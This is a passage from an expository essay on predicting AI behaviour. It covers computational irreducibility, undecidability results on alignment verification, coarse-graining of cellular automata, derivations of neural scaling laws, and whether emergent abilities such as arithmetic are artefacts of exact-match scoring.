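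This gap is probably less helpful in AI training than it sounds, because anyone who found a way to reach the same final weights with a tenth of the arithmetic would presumably use it for the training run itself.

Zwirn's definition is precise enough to allow proofs, but Zwirn acknowledges that nobody has yet used it to prove any function irreducible, including Rule 110.

### Approximate answers to hard problems

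Huneman's evidence for irreducibility was that predicting certain systems is PSPACE-complete. Tabatabaei Ghomi treats this together with NP-hardness, which is better known. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

The standard example of an NP-hard problem is finding the shortest route that visits each of a number of towns once and returns to the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to solve this for 100 towns. The estimate must assume that the demon tries every route, because cleverer exact programs solve typical problems of this size in seconds. They can do so even though the problem is NP-hard, because NP-hardness concerns the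 worst cases.

Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that when a problem is hard to solve exactly, a good approximation may be much easier to find. People assign wedding guests to tables without solving the underlying problem perfectly, and in one experiment an amoeba quickly found reasonable routes. For towns on a map, fast methods can find a route that visits every town and is guaranteed to be at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. But if the distances can be any numbers, guaranteeing a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest is itself NP-hard. So a forecast that is hard to compute exactly may be easy to approximate, but this isn't guaranteed.

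### Prediction comes in degrees

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if predictions must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time, or be perfectly accurate, precise and certain. Scientists do not hold their own predictions to such standards. Their instruments have limited precision, many of their laws give only probabilities, and small errors grow with time. They still regard many things as predictable, because they judge forecasts on a scale from worse to better.

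The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a widely used scale of this kind in 1950. For each day, one takes the probability that the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, subtracts 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The Brier score is the sum of these squares, averaged over all days:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *E*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability given to outcome *j* on day *i*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is 1 or 0. With two outcomes, such as rain and no rain, the best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2.

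Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters, Cautious and Bold, who make the same predictions and are right on 60 per cent of days. Cautious is always 60 per cent confident. When Cautious is right, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and when Cautious is wrong, they add up to 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The average is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. Bold is always 90 per cent confident, so the sum is 0.02 when Bold is right and 1.62 when Bold is wrong, and the average is 0.66.

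| Forecaster | Days right | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Undecided | – | 50% | 0.50 |
| Bold | 60% | 90% | 0.66 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 100% | 2 |

Someone who knew nothing about the weather could score 0.50 by saying 50 per cent every day. Bold does worse than that, and Cautious does only slightly better.

Other scores could reward precision, a longer time horizon or a wider range of cases. If the temperature turns out to be 14 degrees, a forecast of 14.5 should score better than a forecast of 16. Similarly, a forecast that a new language model will solve 70 per cent of a set of problems is good if the model solves 72 per cent, even if nobody could have predicted which ones.

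### A dilemma for computational emergence

Because predictions can be more or less accurate, philosophers who base emergence on irreducibility face a problem. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that if they call something unpredictable whenever nobody can predict it perfectly, then everything in nature is unpredictable, even a pendulum, and calling something emergent conveys almost nothing. If they accept ordinary standards of prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a forecaster will fail. Bedau's 2008 paper refers to accurate and complete derivation, which by this argument makes every physical system emergent.

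This part of the argument is weaker for computers than for nature. Measurement error makes perfect prediction of a real pendulum impossible, but a cellular automaton has no measurement error, and the formula for the growing block is exact. Bedau can therefore demand perfect accuracy and still distinguish the growing block from the R pentomino, provided that the R pentomino has no shortcut. He can apply the same standard to the exact final weights of a training run. Even if those weights have no shortcut, a less detailed property of the model may have one.

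Bedau has also suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by how much computation a simulation needs. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that Hovda found this amount depends partly on the formal language used to describe the system and on what counts as a step. How emergent something is would then be partly a matter of choice, which the appeal to irreducibility was meant to avoid.

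Zwirn defends irreducibility as the objective core of emergence, although he does not discuss these objections. Like Bedau, he treats the lack of a shortcut as a fact about the process, separate from people's surprise at the result. His defence does not answer the argument about degrees, because his definition is about computing exact values. It includes approximations only if one can quickly recover the exact result from them, which a rough forecast does not allow.

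*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes too far in the other direction. It calls Wolfram's message misleading and attributes irreducibility to a failure to find the right variables. In its example, air molecules move chaotically, but a simple law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. However, the gas law does not give any molecule's path, which may be irreducible even though the pressure is easy to predict. Some apparently irreducible automata likewise have predictable coarse versions.

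### Rice's theorem and a single model

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the halting problem to nearly every question about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

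*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. It shows that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether all the system's outputs would pass a given test of acceptability. As with the halting problem, if such a program existed, one could build a system that runs it on the system's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works for every possible program. The question may still be answerable for a particular language model.

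Melo and colleagues also show that the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers. Such a network does the same amount of computation for every input, so it always stops, and if its inputs are *L* bits long, one could in principle test all 2^*L* of them. This is infeasible in practice, since even 300-bit inputs outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. A chatbot runs its network once for each token and might never produce the token that ends the answer, so developers limit the number of tokens. If a program calls the model in an open-ended loop, as many AI agents do, the question can become undecidable again. Limiting the total number of steps makes it decidable.

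Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness helps very little. He accepts that exhaustive search would settle the question for one fixed, finite system, but argues that the search is PSPACE-hard in the worst case and that no procedure can certify a property across all finite systems. He thinks a guarantee has to cover all finite systems because an AI that rewrites itself might become a different one. That is a reasonable worry about self-modifying AI, but forecasting one fixed model does not require a method that works for every system.

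These results also concern exact guarantees. Gumbau Mezquita notes that not every property is hard to check and that the undecidability results block probabilistic methods only when those methods aim at an exact guarantee. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's similar result that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for networks with a fixed number of layers and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. It adds that particular systems and properties may still be easy to check.

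Tolerating a small error in an estimate can save a lot of work. One can estimate how often a model adds three-digit numbers correctly by testing 2,400 randomly chosen pairs instead of all 810,000. In about 95 of 100 such tests, the result will be within two percentage points of the true rate, and 2,400 pairs would be enough even if there were a trillion to choose from. But the sample could easily miss a mistake that affects only a handful of pairs, so it cannot guarantee that the model always adds correctly.

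Designers can sometimes make a guarantee easy by building it into the system. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Without a constraint, the network might output a number above 1. If its last step limits every result to the range from 0 to 1, no output can fall outside that range, whatever weights training produces. One can derive this guarantee by a shortcut before training begins.

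### Wolfram on machine learning

Wolfram himself applies irreducibility to AI in his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*. He replaces neural networks with much simpler systems called rule arrays. A rule array resembles a cellular automaton, except that each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. To train one, he changes a randomly chosen cell's rule and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

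In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that would die out after exactly 50 ticks. Different sequences of random changes led to different arrays that all achieved this, most of them in complicated ways with no recognisable mechanism, even though a simple solution was easy to construct by hand. Wolfram concludes that training finds whatever complicated behaviour happens to work. He infers a trade-off between predictability and computing power, because a system that makes full use of its computing power will be capable of irreducible behaviour, which people cannot know in advance.

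Wolfram judges that the trained arrays are irreducible from how complicated they look and from his general conjecture, but the essay does not prove it. Rule 90 shows that such judgements can be wrong. Even if he is right about the arrays, the conclusion may not apply to language models, which have a different structure and learn by a different method.

His experiments also show that an ability can be easy to forecast even when its mechanism is hard to forecast. In another experiment, he trained arrays to compute a mathematical function, using 50,000 random changes. Different sequences of changes produced different arrays, but almost all of them computed the function accurately. Anyone who had seen a few of these runs could have predicted that the next would succeed, without knowing how the array would work.

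Wolfram writes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", and that large machine-learning systems often show smooth training curves. He is unsure how much people can learn from such regularities about the things they care about. He also predicts from irreducibility itself that trained systems will usually fail at tasks that require them to get every step of an irreducible computation right.

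### From undecidability to unpredictable agents

Some papers from 2025 argue that advanced AI must be unpredictable because of what it can compute. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue that a generally intelligent AI must be a universal computer, and therefore that nobody outside it could fully predict or control it. They also cite Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. They argue that an AI system will encounter such statements and have to rely on heuristics or outside data, which "may lead to unpredictable outcomes".

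Gödel's theorem does not support that last step, because it concerns what one can prove, not what a program does when it fails to find a proof. A program that gives up after a million steps and prints "unknown" is easy to predict in such cases. Universality is not enough to support the step either, since an ordinary laptop is a universal computer apart from its limited memory, and we can still predict that its calculator will show 4 for 2 + 2.

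Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to prove formally that autonomy implies undecidability. An agent counts as autonomous if it has its own internal states, generates actions from them, and can read and change its environment. Azadi argues that such an agent could use the environment as unlimited memory and so act as a universal computer. No procedure could then determine, for every starting state, whether the agent will ever reach a given condition.

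Azadi acknowledges that the proof requires unbounded resources, and one of the paper's lemmas implies that the behaviour of finite machines is decidable. The proof shows that some questions about an idealised agent have no general solution, but this does not rule out accurate forecasts of what the agent will do in most situations. Azadi also denies that AI systems can have genuine autonomy, so on the paper's own terms the theorem does not apply to them.

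Azadi's further claim that undecidability implies irreducibility is mistaken. Suppose a universal computer waits 2 ticks before its first step, 4 before its second, 8 before its third, and so on. Its halting problem is still undecidable, but finding its state after a million ticks requires simulating fewer than 20 steps, because it spends the rest of the time waiting.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines undecidability with chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster knows the starting state with an error of *ε* and can tolerate an error of *δ*, the forecast remains useful for a time of roughly

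*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*δ* / *Cε*)

where *λ* is the rate at which errors grow and *C* is a constant. Suppose that errors grow tenfold every day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by only three days. Ganguly argues, in a proof sketch, that no agent can compute how far ahead it can predict for every chaotic environment. This again concerns a method for all cases, and where the growth rate is known, the formula gives an estimate for a single one. The paper suggests that errors in long chains of reasoning by language models may have a similar cause, but offers this as an illustration and not as an empirical finding.

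## Predicting the whole from a coarser description

Most arguments for irreducibility concern a system's exact state. A forecaster who needs less detail can try coarse-graining, which groups many micro states together to give a less detailed description. A weather map gives one temperature for a whole town and leaves out the motion of each air molecule. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld used the 256 cellular automaton rules that Wolfram had studied to test whether irreducible systems can have predictable coarse versions.

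### Blurring first or last

Israeli and Goldenfeld cut the row of cells into blocks of equal length and replace each block by a single coarse cell. They then look for a rule that updates the coarse cells without going back to the original ones. Such a rule is valid only if running the detailed system and then blurring the result always gives the same answer as blurring the starting row and then running the coarse rule. In symbols,

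*G*( *A*^(*Tt*)(*s*) ) = *B*^*t*( *G*(*s*) )

for every starting row *s* and every number of coarse steps *t*. Here *A* is the detailed rule, *B* is the coarse rule, *G* is the blurring, and *T* is the number of ticks in one coarse step. The superscripts show how many times to apply each rule.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, so it belongs to Wolfram's class 3. Under it, a cell is on at the next tick if it and both its neighbours are on now, or if one neighbour is on while the other neighbour and the cell itself are off. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in threes, count a coarse cell as on only if all three of its cells are on, and let three ticks make one coarse step. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is on only if it and both its neighbours were on one coarse step earlier.

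Three adjacent cells can all be on only if those three and the cell on either side were all on one tick earlier, because any other way of turning on the first two leaves the third off. Likewise, five cells in a row require seven a tick earlier, and seven require nine. A block is therefore all on after three ticks exactly when it and the two blocks beside it were all on at the start, so the blocks follow Rule 128.

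Blocks of two cells, with each coarse step covering two ticks, do not work in the same way. The rows 00 11 00 and 01 11 00 both have the coarse description off, on, off. After two ticks, the middle pair is 11 for the first row and 00 for the second, so no coarse rule could predict both correctly.

Rule 128 is easy to predict because a run of on cells loses one cell at each end per step. If 100 neighbouring blocks in Rule 146 are all on and the blocks on either side are not, the last solid block will be gone after 50 coarse steps, or 150 ticks. This feature of Rule 146 can therefore be predicted without simulating every tick, even though there may be no such shortcut for the system's exact state.

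### Relevant and irrelevant detail

Blurring can discard two sorts of detail. The first is irrelevant detail, which can be changed without making a lasting difference to the system. In Rule 146, for example, the effects of swapping certain six-cell blocks for others die out after a few ticks. Treating those blocks as the same therefore reduces the 64 possible blocks to 62 and loses nothing that matters in the long run.

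A relevant detail affects the future. Replacing one three-cell block in Rule 146 with another can have effects that spread without limit. But if neither block has all three cells on, both count as off in the coarser description, so the forecast from Rule 128 doesn't change and is still correct.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, gives a more general illustration with two hypothetical systems. The first always settles into one of two repeating cycles, and the details of its starting state matter only for which cycle it reaches. The second is chaotic but always stays in one of two regions. Every detail of its starting state affects its exact path, but a coarse description can still be enough to predict which region it stays in.

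A complicated rule can have a simple coarse version only if the coarsening discards relevant detail, so a coarse rule can only be used to answer questions about its own variables. With Rule 128, one can work out when the solid blocks in Rule 146 will vanish, but not whether a particular cell will be on or how many cells will be on. The system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and the forecaster chooses among them based on what they want to know.

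In Rule 184, a simple model of a one-lane road, a well-chosen description lets one follow traffic jams without following each car. Each "on" cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in pairs and record only whether a pair contains no cars, one or two. These three states follow a rule of their own, and long stretches of full pairs are traffic jams.

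### How often coarse-graining works

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the rules one gets from them by exchanging left and right or on and off. Rule 154 and its variants belong to class 2, so even a rule with simple behaviour may be hard to coarse-grain by this method. The number of possible descriptions grows very fast with block size, from 65,534 ways to sort blocks of four cells into on and off to over four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed on the 16 rules only because they lacked the computing power to search further.

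The figure of 240 includes some coarse versions that are nearly useless. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, has Rule 0 as a coarse version, and under Rule 0 every cell goes off at once and stays off. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If a coarse cell is on only when its block is 01010, every coarse cell will be off after the first step. The forecast is always correct but gives almost no information, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

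They also give better examples. In one automaton, each cell carries a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The automaton's full behaviour is irreducible if Rule 110's is, but the digits alone are easy to predict. In their longer paper, they examine a 14-state automaton that can imitate every other automaton. After they filled in some entries in its rule table that its designers had left open, it had a four-state coarse version in which nothing ever changes. With this version, one can track three kinds of lasting structure while ignoring everything more complicated. Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out useful coarse forecasts, but whether one exists for a given question has to be checked case by case.

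Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised to find so many coarse versions. With blocks of two cells, they could reduce about a third of the 256 rules to a two-state rule, but only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state rules allowed this. The eight bits of the original rule generate all 4,096 entries in the table that gives the next state of a four-cell block. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that such a large table with so little information in it must contain many regularities, which make a coarse version likely. They conjecture that almost every automaton has one at a large enough scale. Their experiments support this but don't prove it, and some of the experiments count trivial versions like Rule 0.

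This explanation requires a short rule that is the same for every cell. A language model's learning rule is also short, but its training data are not, and each weight ends up with its own value. The explanation therefore gives no reason to expect simple large-scale laws in language models, so researchers have to look for them case by case.

### Effective theories and how to test for them

An effective theory is a set of laws over coarse-grained variables that makes predictions without using microscopic facts. The standard example is fluid dynamics. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and simulating them would require tracking the position and momentum of each. As Krakauer and colleagues explain, fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that someone who knows them would not forecast any better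 by learning more about single molecules.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, turn this idea into a formal test. They compare a detailed process *X* with a coarse description *Z* of it, and call *Z* informationally closed if

I( past of *Z* ; future of *Z* ) = I( past of *X* ; future of *Z* )

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two sides are equal, a forecaster who knows only the coarse history can predict the coarse future as well as one who knows every detail.

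Their example is a gas of *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. Suppose there are 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and *q* is 1. The number on the left then falls to 29 with a probability of three quarters and rises to 31 with a probability of one quarter. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the number on the left is informationally closed. The same idea can save a lot of computation in simulations of how refugees move between camps. Under certain conditions, one can simulate the number of people at each place instead of each person, and the amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of places.

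Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure. In a causally closed system, someone who can set only the coarse variables has as much control over their future as someone who can also set the details. They also define computational closure, which compares the smallest models that predict each level as well as possible from its own past. The coarse level is computationally closed if its model is a coarse-graining of the detailed level's model. This is close to the condition for cellular automata, because coarse-graining the system and then building the model gives the same result as building the model and then coarse-graining it. When the coarse description depends only on the system's present state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

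Trivial descriptions can also pass these tests. If part of a system is pure noise, nothing predicts it, so the micro facts are no more help in predicting it than its own past, and that part counts as informationally closed. Rosas and colleagues therefore also ask what computation takes place at the coarse level, and noise involves none.

A language model's training loss would almost certainly fail the test if it were applied strictly. The micro facts of a training run include the order of the data, so they determine the later loss, including its small fluctuations from one batch of text to the next. Whether the next batch will be hard can't be predicted from earlier values of the loss. An effective theory of training can therefore only be approximate, which is a problem only if one demands perfect forecasts.

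### Why a trained network is harder than a fluid

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and propose that a system is typically emergent if it meets at least some of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts brings a new organisation with a simpler description | Molecules that form a fluid |
| Criticality | A rapid change brings such an organisation | A phase transition in water |
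| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation | A network that keeps track of a game board |
| Novel bases | The system develops a small set of building blocks to encode regularities | Cells in the visual system that act as filters |
| Generalisation | What the system gained from one task helps with others | Brain maps of space that also handle other information |

They also divide emergent systems by the source of their complexity. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as water or a crystal, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce complex behaviour. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the complexity comes largely from a complex environment the system has adapted to.

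A theory of fluids is easier to find than a theory of neural networks. Water molecules are all alike, so averaging over them loses little of interest. Training adjusts each weight of a network separately, so replacing the weights with their average would destroy most of what the network has learned. It is also harder to specify what is being varied in a language model. A physicist who studies freezing changes the temperature, which is a single number, whereas "scale" in a language model covers billions of interdependent weights and a huge body of text with its own structure.

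Krakauer and colleagues require evidence that coarse variables inside a network explain its behaviour, which test scores alone can't provide. In an example they discuss, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. They find only weak evidence that the network relied on this representation to choose legal moves. Although the representation looks like compression, another study described it as a large "bag of heuristics".

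A related problem, described in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), is that deep learning researchers often can't tell whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. Biologists, by contrast, can often tell whether a question concerns molecules, cells or whole organisms. Without clear levels like these, researchers don't know which coarse variables to try.

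Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They point out that researchers know the learning rule exactly and can measure every weight at every step, which physicists can rarely do with their own systems. The obstacle is complexity, and they expect to overcome it with a theory of averages and other coarse statistics. Their analogy is the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles but which is accurate for real gases. Similarly, researchers can often calculate how a whole population of neurons changes during training, without tracking each one, by assuming that every layer has infinitely many. According to Nguyen, such calculations have allowed researchers to predict how the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) changes with model size.

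Krakauer and colleagues set a standard for explanation, but forecasters can sometimes make predictions without an explanation. A reliable relationship between quantities measurable from outside the network may support good forecasts even when nobody has found the variables inside it. The scaling law for loss is the main example.

### Is the scaling law an effective theory?

Like an effective theory, a scaling law relates only coarse variables, such as loss and computing power. But researchers find it by fitting curves, and they must refit its constants for each new family of models. Simon and colleagues therefore class scaling laws as simple empirical laws, along with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law for gases. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) also calls scaling laws "largely empirical".

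Kepler found the laws of planetary motion by studying observations, and Newton later derived them from a theory of gravity. The derivation also showed where the laws fail, since planets pull on each other as well as on the sun. Like Kepler's laws before Newton, scaling laws have no accepted derivation yet, so they are empirical macro laws, though they might one day become part of an effective theory.

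Scaling laws have a good record as empirical laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that loss falls as a simple power law over many orders of magnitude in model size, data and computing power. Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few predictive frameworks in deep learning that extrapolate well, though researchers are still revising their exact form. The record can't provide a reason to expect the same curve at the next scale or a warning of when it will bend, but a derivation of the laws could provide both.

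### Attempts to derive the scaling law

The most popular explanation is that the loss follows a power law because the training data contains power laws. Suppose a model must learn many skills, the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), and the model learns the most common skills first. Once it has learned *n* of them, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*a*, which is a power law. However, to predict the exponent *a*, one would need to know how often language requires each skill, and nobody has a list of these frequencies.

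Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replace the list of skills with two quantities that they can measure. The first is how strongly tokens at a given distance are correlated. In the texts they studied, the correlation between tokens *n* places apart falls roughly as *n*^(−*β*). A sample of *D* tokens gives these correlations with a random error of about *D*^(−1/2), so a model can learn only from correlations larger than that. The greatest distance at which it can do so is

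*n*\* ∝ *D*^(1/(2*β*))

The second quantity is how much easier it becomes to predict the next token when one knows more of the preceding text. The uncertainty that still more context could remove falls roughly as *n*^(−*γ*). Substituting *n*\* for *n* gives

loss − *c* ∝ *D*^(−*γ*/(2*β*))

where *c* is the floor on the loss.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers measured *γ* = 0.325 and *β* = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. A model trained on a hundred times as much text should be able to use about 14 times as much context, and its reducible loss should be 57 per cent lower. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The researchers then trained small language models on different amounts of text from each collection, and the loss fell at rates consistent with both predictions.

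This result is impressive because they did not adjust the exponent to fit the curves it predicts. But the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current systems accept 100,000 or more. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its reach, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. Finally, they estimated *γ* from the losses of trained models, because there are far too many possible contexts to measure it by counting words. The method therefore still requires training a fairly good model first.

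Liu and Gore propose that the exponents are the same for a wide range of texts. Their formula is

loss = *c*₁/*τ*^(1/3) + *c*₂/*m* + *c*₃/*ℓ* + *L*₀

Here *τ* is the training time, weighted by the learning rate, *m* is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token), *ℓ* is the number of layers, and *L*₀ is the floor. The *τ* term shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the cube root of *τ*, because the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities yields ever smaller corrections as its next-token predictions become more confident. The *m* term arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere, causing an error that is inversely proportional to the width. The *ℓ* term shrinks as layers are added because many layers make similar small improvements, and their errors partly average out.

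A network of width *m* and depth *ℓ* has about 12*m*²*ℓ* weights. If width and depth grow in the best proportion, their combined error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of weights. Computing power, *C*, is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. If it is divided in the best way between weights and data, the reducible loss falls as *C*^(−1/6), so ten times the computing power removes about 32 per cent of that loss.

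Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, and found good agreement. They measured the Pythia losses themselves, using public checkpoints. The evidence is strongest for training time, where they let the exponent vary for four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. It is weaker for width and depth, where they fitted three constants to only six Pythia models, though the Chinchilla results add some support. For data size, the original Chinchilla study found an exponent of 0.28, and a later reanalysis found 0.37. Both are near one third, but they are too far apart to confirm it precisely. Liu and Gore call their proposal a hypothesis that needs more testing.

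Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation implies that a hundred times as much data would reduce the reducible loss by 57 per cent for TinyStories and 48 per cent for the Wikipedia articles, whereas Liu and Gore's implies a fall of 78 per cent for both. Liu and Gore suggest that both derivations could be right, but about different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probabilities widely and the statistics of the text determine the exponent. Later, its predictions become sharper and the one-third law applies. They leave open what determines which stage matters most in practice.

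Part of the disagreement may also come from measuring different things. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of text while ensuring that neither model size nor computing power was the bottleneck. Liu and Gore treat the amount of data mainly as a substitute for the number of training steps, because large models usually see each text only once. Training on the same text repeatedly could separate the two effects. If the number of steps matters rather than the amount of text, the loss should keep falling for some time without new text.

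Even if researchers settled the exponents, they would still need the coefficients, which set the size of each part of the loss. Liu and Gore expect the coefficients to depend on the data and the model's design, and they obtain them by fitting. For now, forecasting a large model's loss requires training smaller ones.

### From loss to abilities

Even a perfect law for predicting a model's loss would not show which abilities the model will have. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that learning to add lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1. The average loss then falls by only 0.000029, which is smaller than the error of any realistic forecast. Two models with the same loss may therefore differ in whether they can add. Averaging removes the information needed to tell them apart, so a law about average loss can't be used to predict whether a model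 can add, just as Rule 128 can't be used to find the state of a single cell.

A smooth loss curve does not show that abilities improve smoothly, because the average loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns thousands of skills suddenly, each at a different time. Even if a forecaster knew from the curve how many skills a larger model would learn, they would need to know the order in which models learn skills to predict which ones. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theory yet of which tasks larger models will be able to do.

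Forecasting an ability requires a variable that distinguishes models that have it from models that don't. For addition, that variable might be the loss on sums alone. Researchers can also fit a second curve that predicts the score on a particular test from the overall loss, but this curve is another empirical law, and it can be wrong even when the forecast of the loss is right.

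## Sudden jumps that come from how ability is scored

Three-digit addition is the best-known ability that nobody could predict from the loss curve. The test comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, and a typical problem is 556 + 497. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of these sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that developers can predict how good a model will be in general but not which specific abilities it will have, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather.

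The threshold near 13 billion parameters was specific to GPT-3. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, gave three-digit additions to three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the models got between 98.5 and 100 per cent right. Their sums were easier than GPT-3's because they never required carrying a digit, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference in scores.

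### Why all-or-nothing scores jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simple explanation for such jumps. The usual score for arithmetic is exact match, which gives one point if the whole answer is correct and none otherwise. If an answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

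accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

For answers of ten tokens, this gives the following results.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, the chance of getting each token right only doubles, but the share of perfect answers rises about 900-fold. The early progress is too small to see on a graph of exact match against model size.

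A short test hides gradual improvement even more. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. A rise also looks more abrupt when there are few large models to test. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the published scores do not show how suddenly its ability to add improved with size.

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to forecast accuracy while scores are still at zero. Since *p* equals e^(−loss), accuracy is roughly e^(−*L* × loss). Suppose the loss on the answer tokens is 2.77 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.69 for one with a billion. Both models would probably score zero on 100 ten-token questions. But the loss has fallen to a quarter, and if it does so again with each tenfold increase in size, it will be 0.17 at 10 billion parameters and 0.043 at 100 billion. The forecast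 accuracy is then 18 per cent at 10 billion parameters and 65 per cent at 100 billion.

GPT-3's scores suggest that addition improved quickly even by this measure. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, 8 per cent accuracy means getting each digit right 43 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent accuracy means 93 per cent. The loss per digit therefore fell by a factor of about 11 while the model grew thirteenfold. Under Liu and Gore's law, the part of the average loss that depends on model size would have fallen only about 2.4-fold.

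Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on different tokens are not independent. It is also not obvious what the parts of an answer are, because a model may have to get several things right to produce a single token. Llama 3 8B represents a three-digit number as one token, so the formula with *L* = 1 would predict no sharpening. But Baeumel and colleagues, who studied this model among others, found that largely separate groups of neurons produce the hundreds, tens and units. In their example, a model is adding 347 and 231, and the researchers replace the activity of its "units" neurons with activity recorded while it added 261 and 512. The answer changes from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended change in 33 to 68.5 per cent of additions, depending on the digit.

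### What happened when the score changed

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The researchers scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. For answers of four or five digits, exact match jumped with model size, whereas edit distance improved gradually. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match.

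Four model sizes are too few to show that a curve is smooth. The results for answers of different lengths are more convincing, because accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the number of digits, as the formula implies. A sudden change inside the larger models would not by itself explain that pattern.

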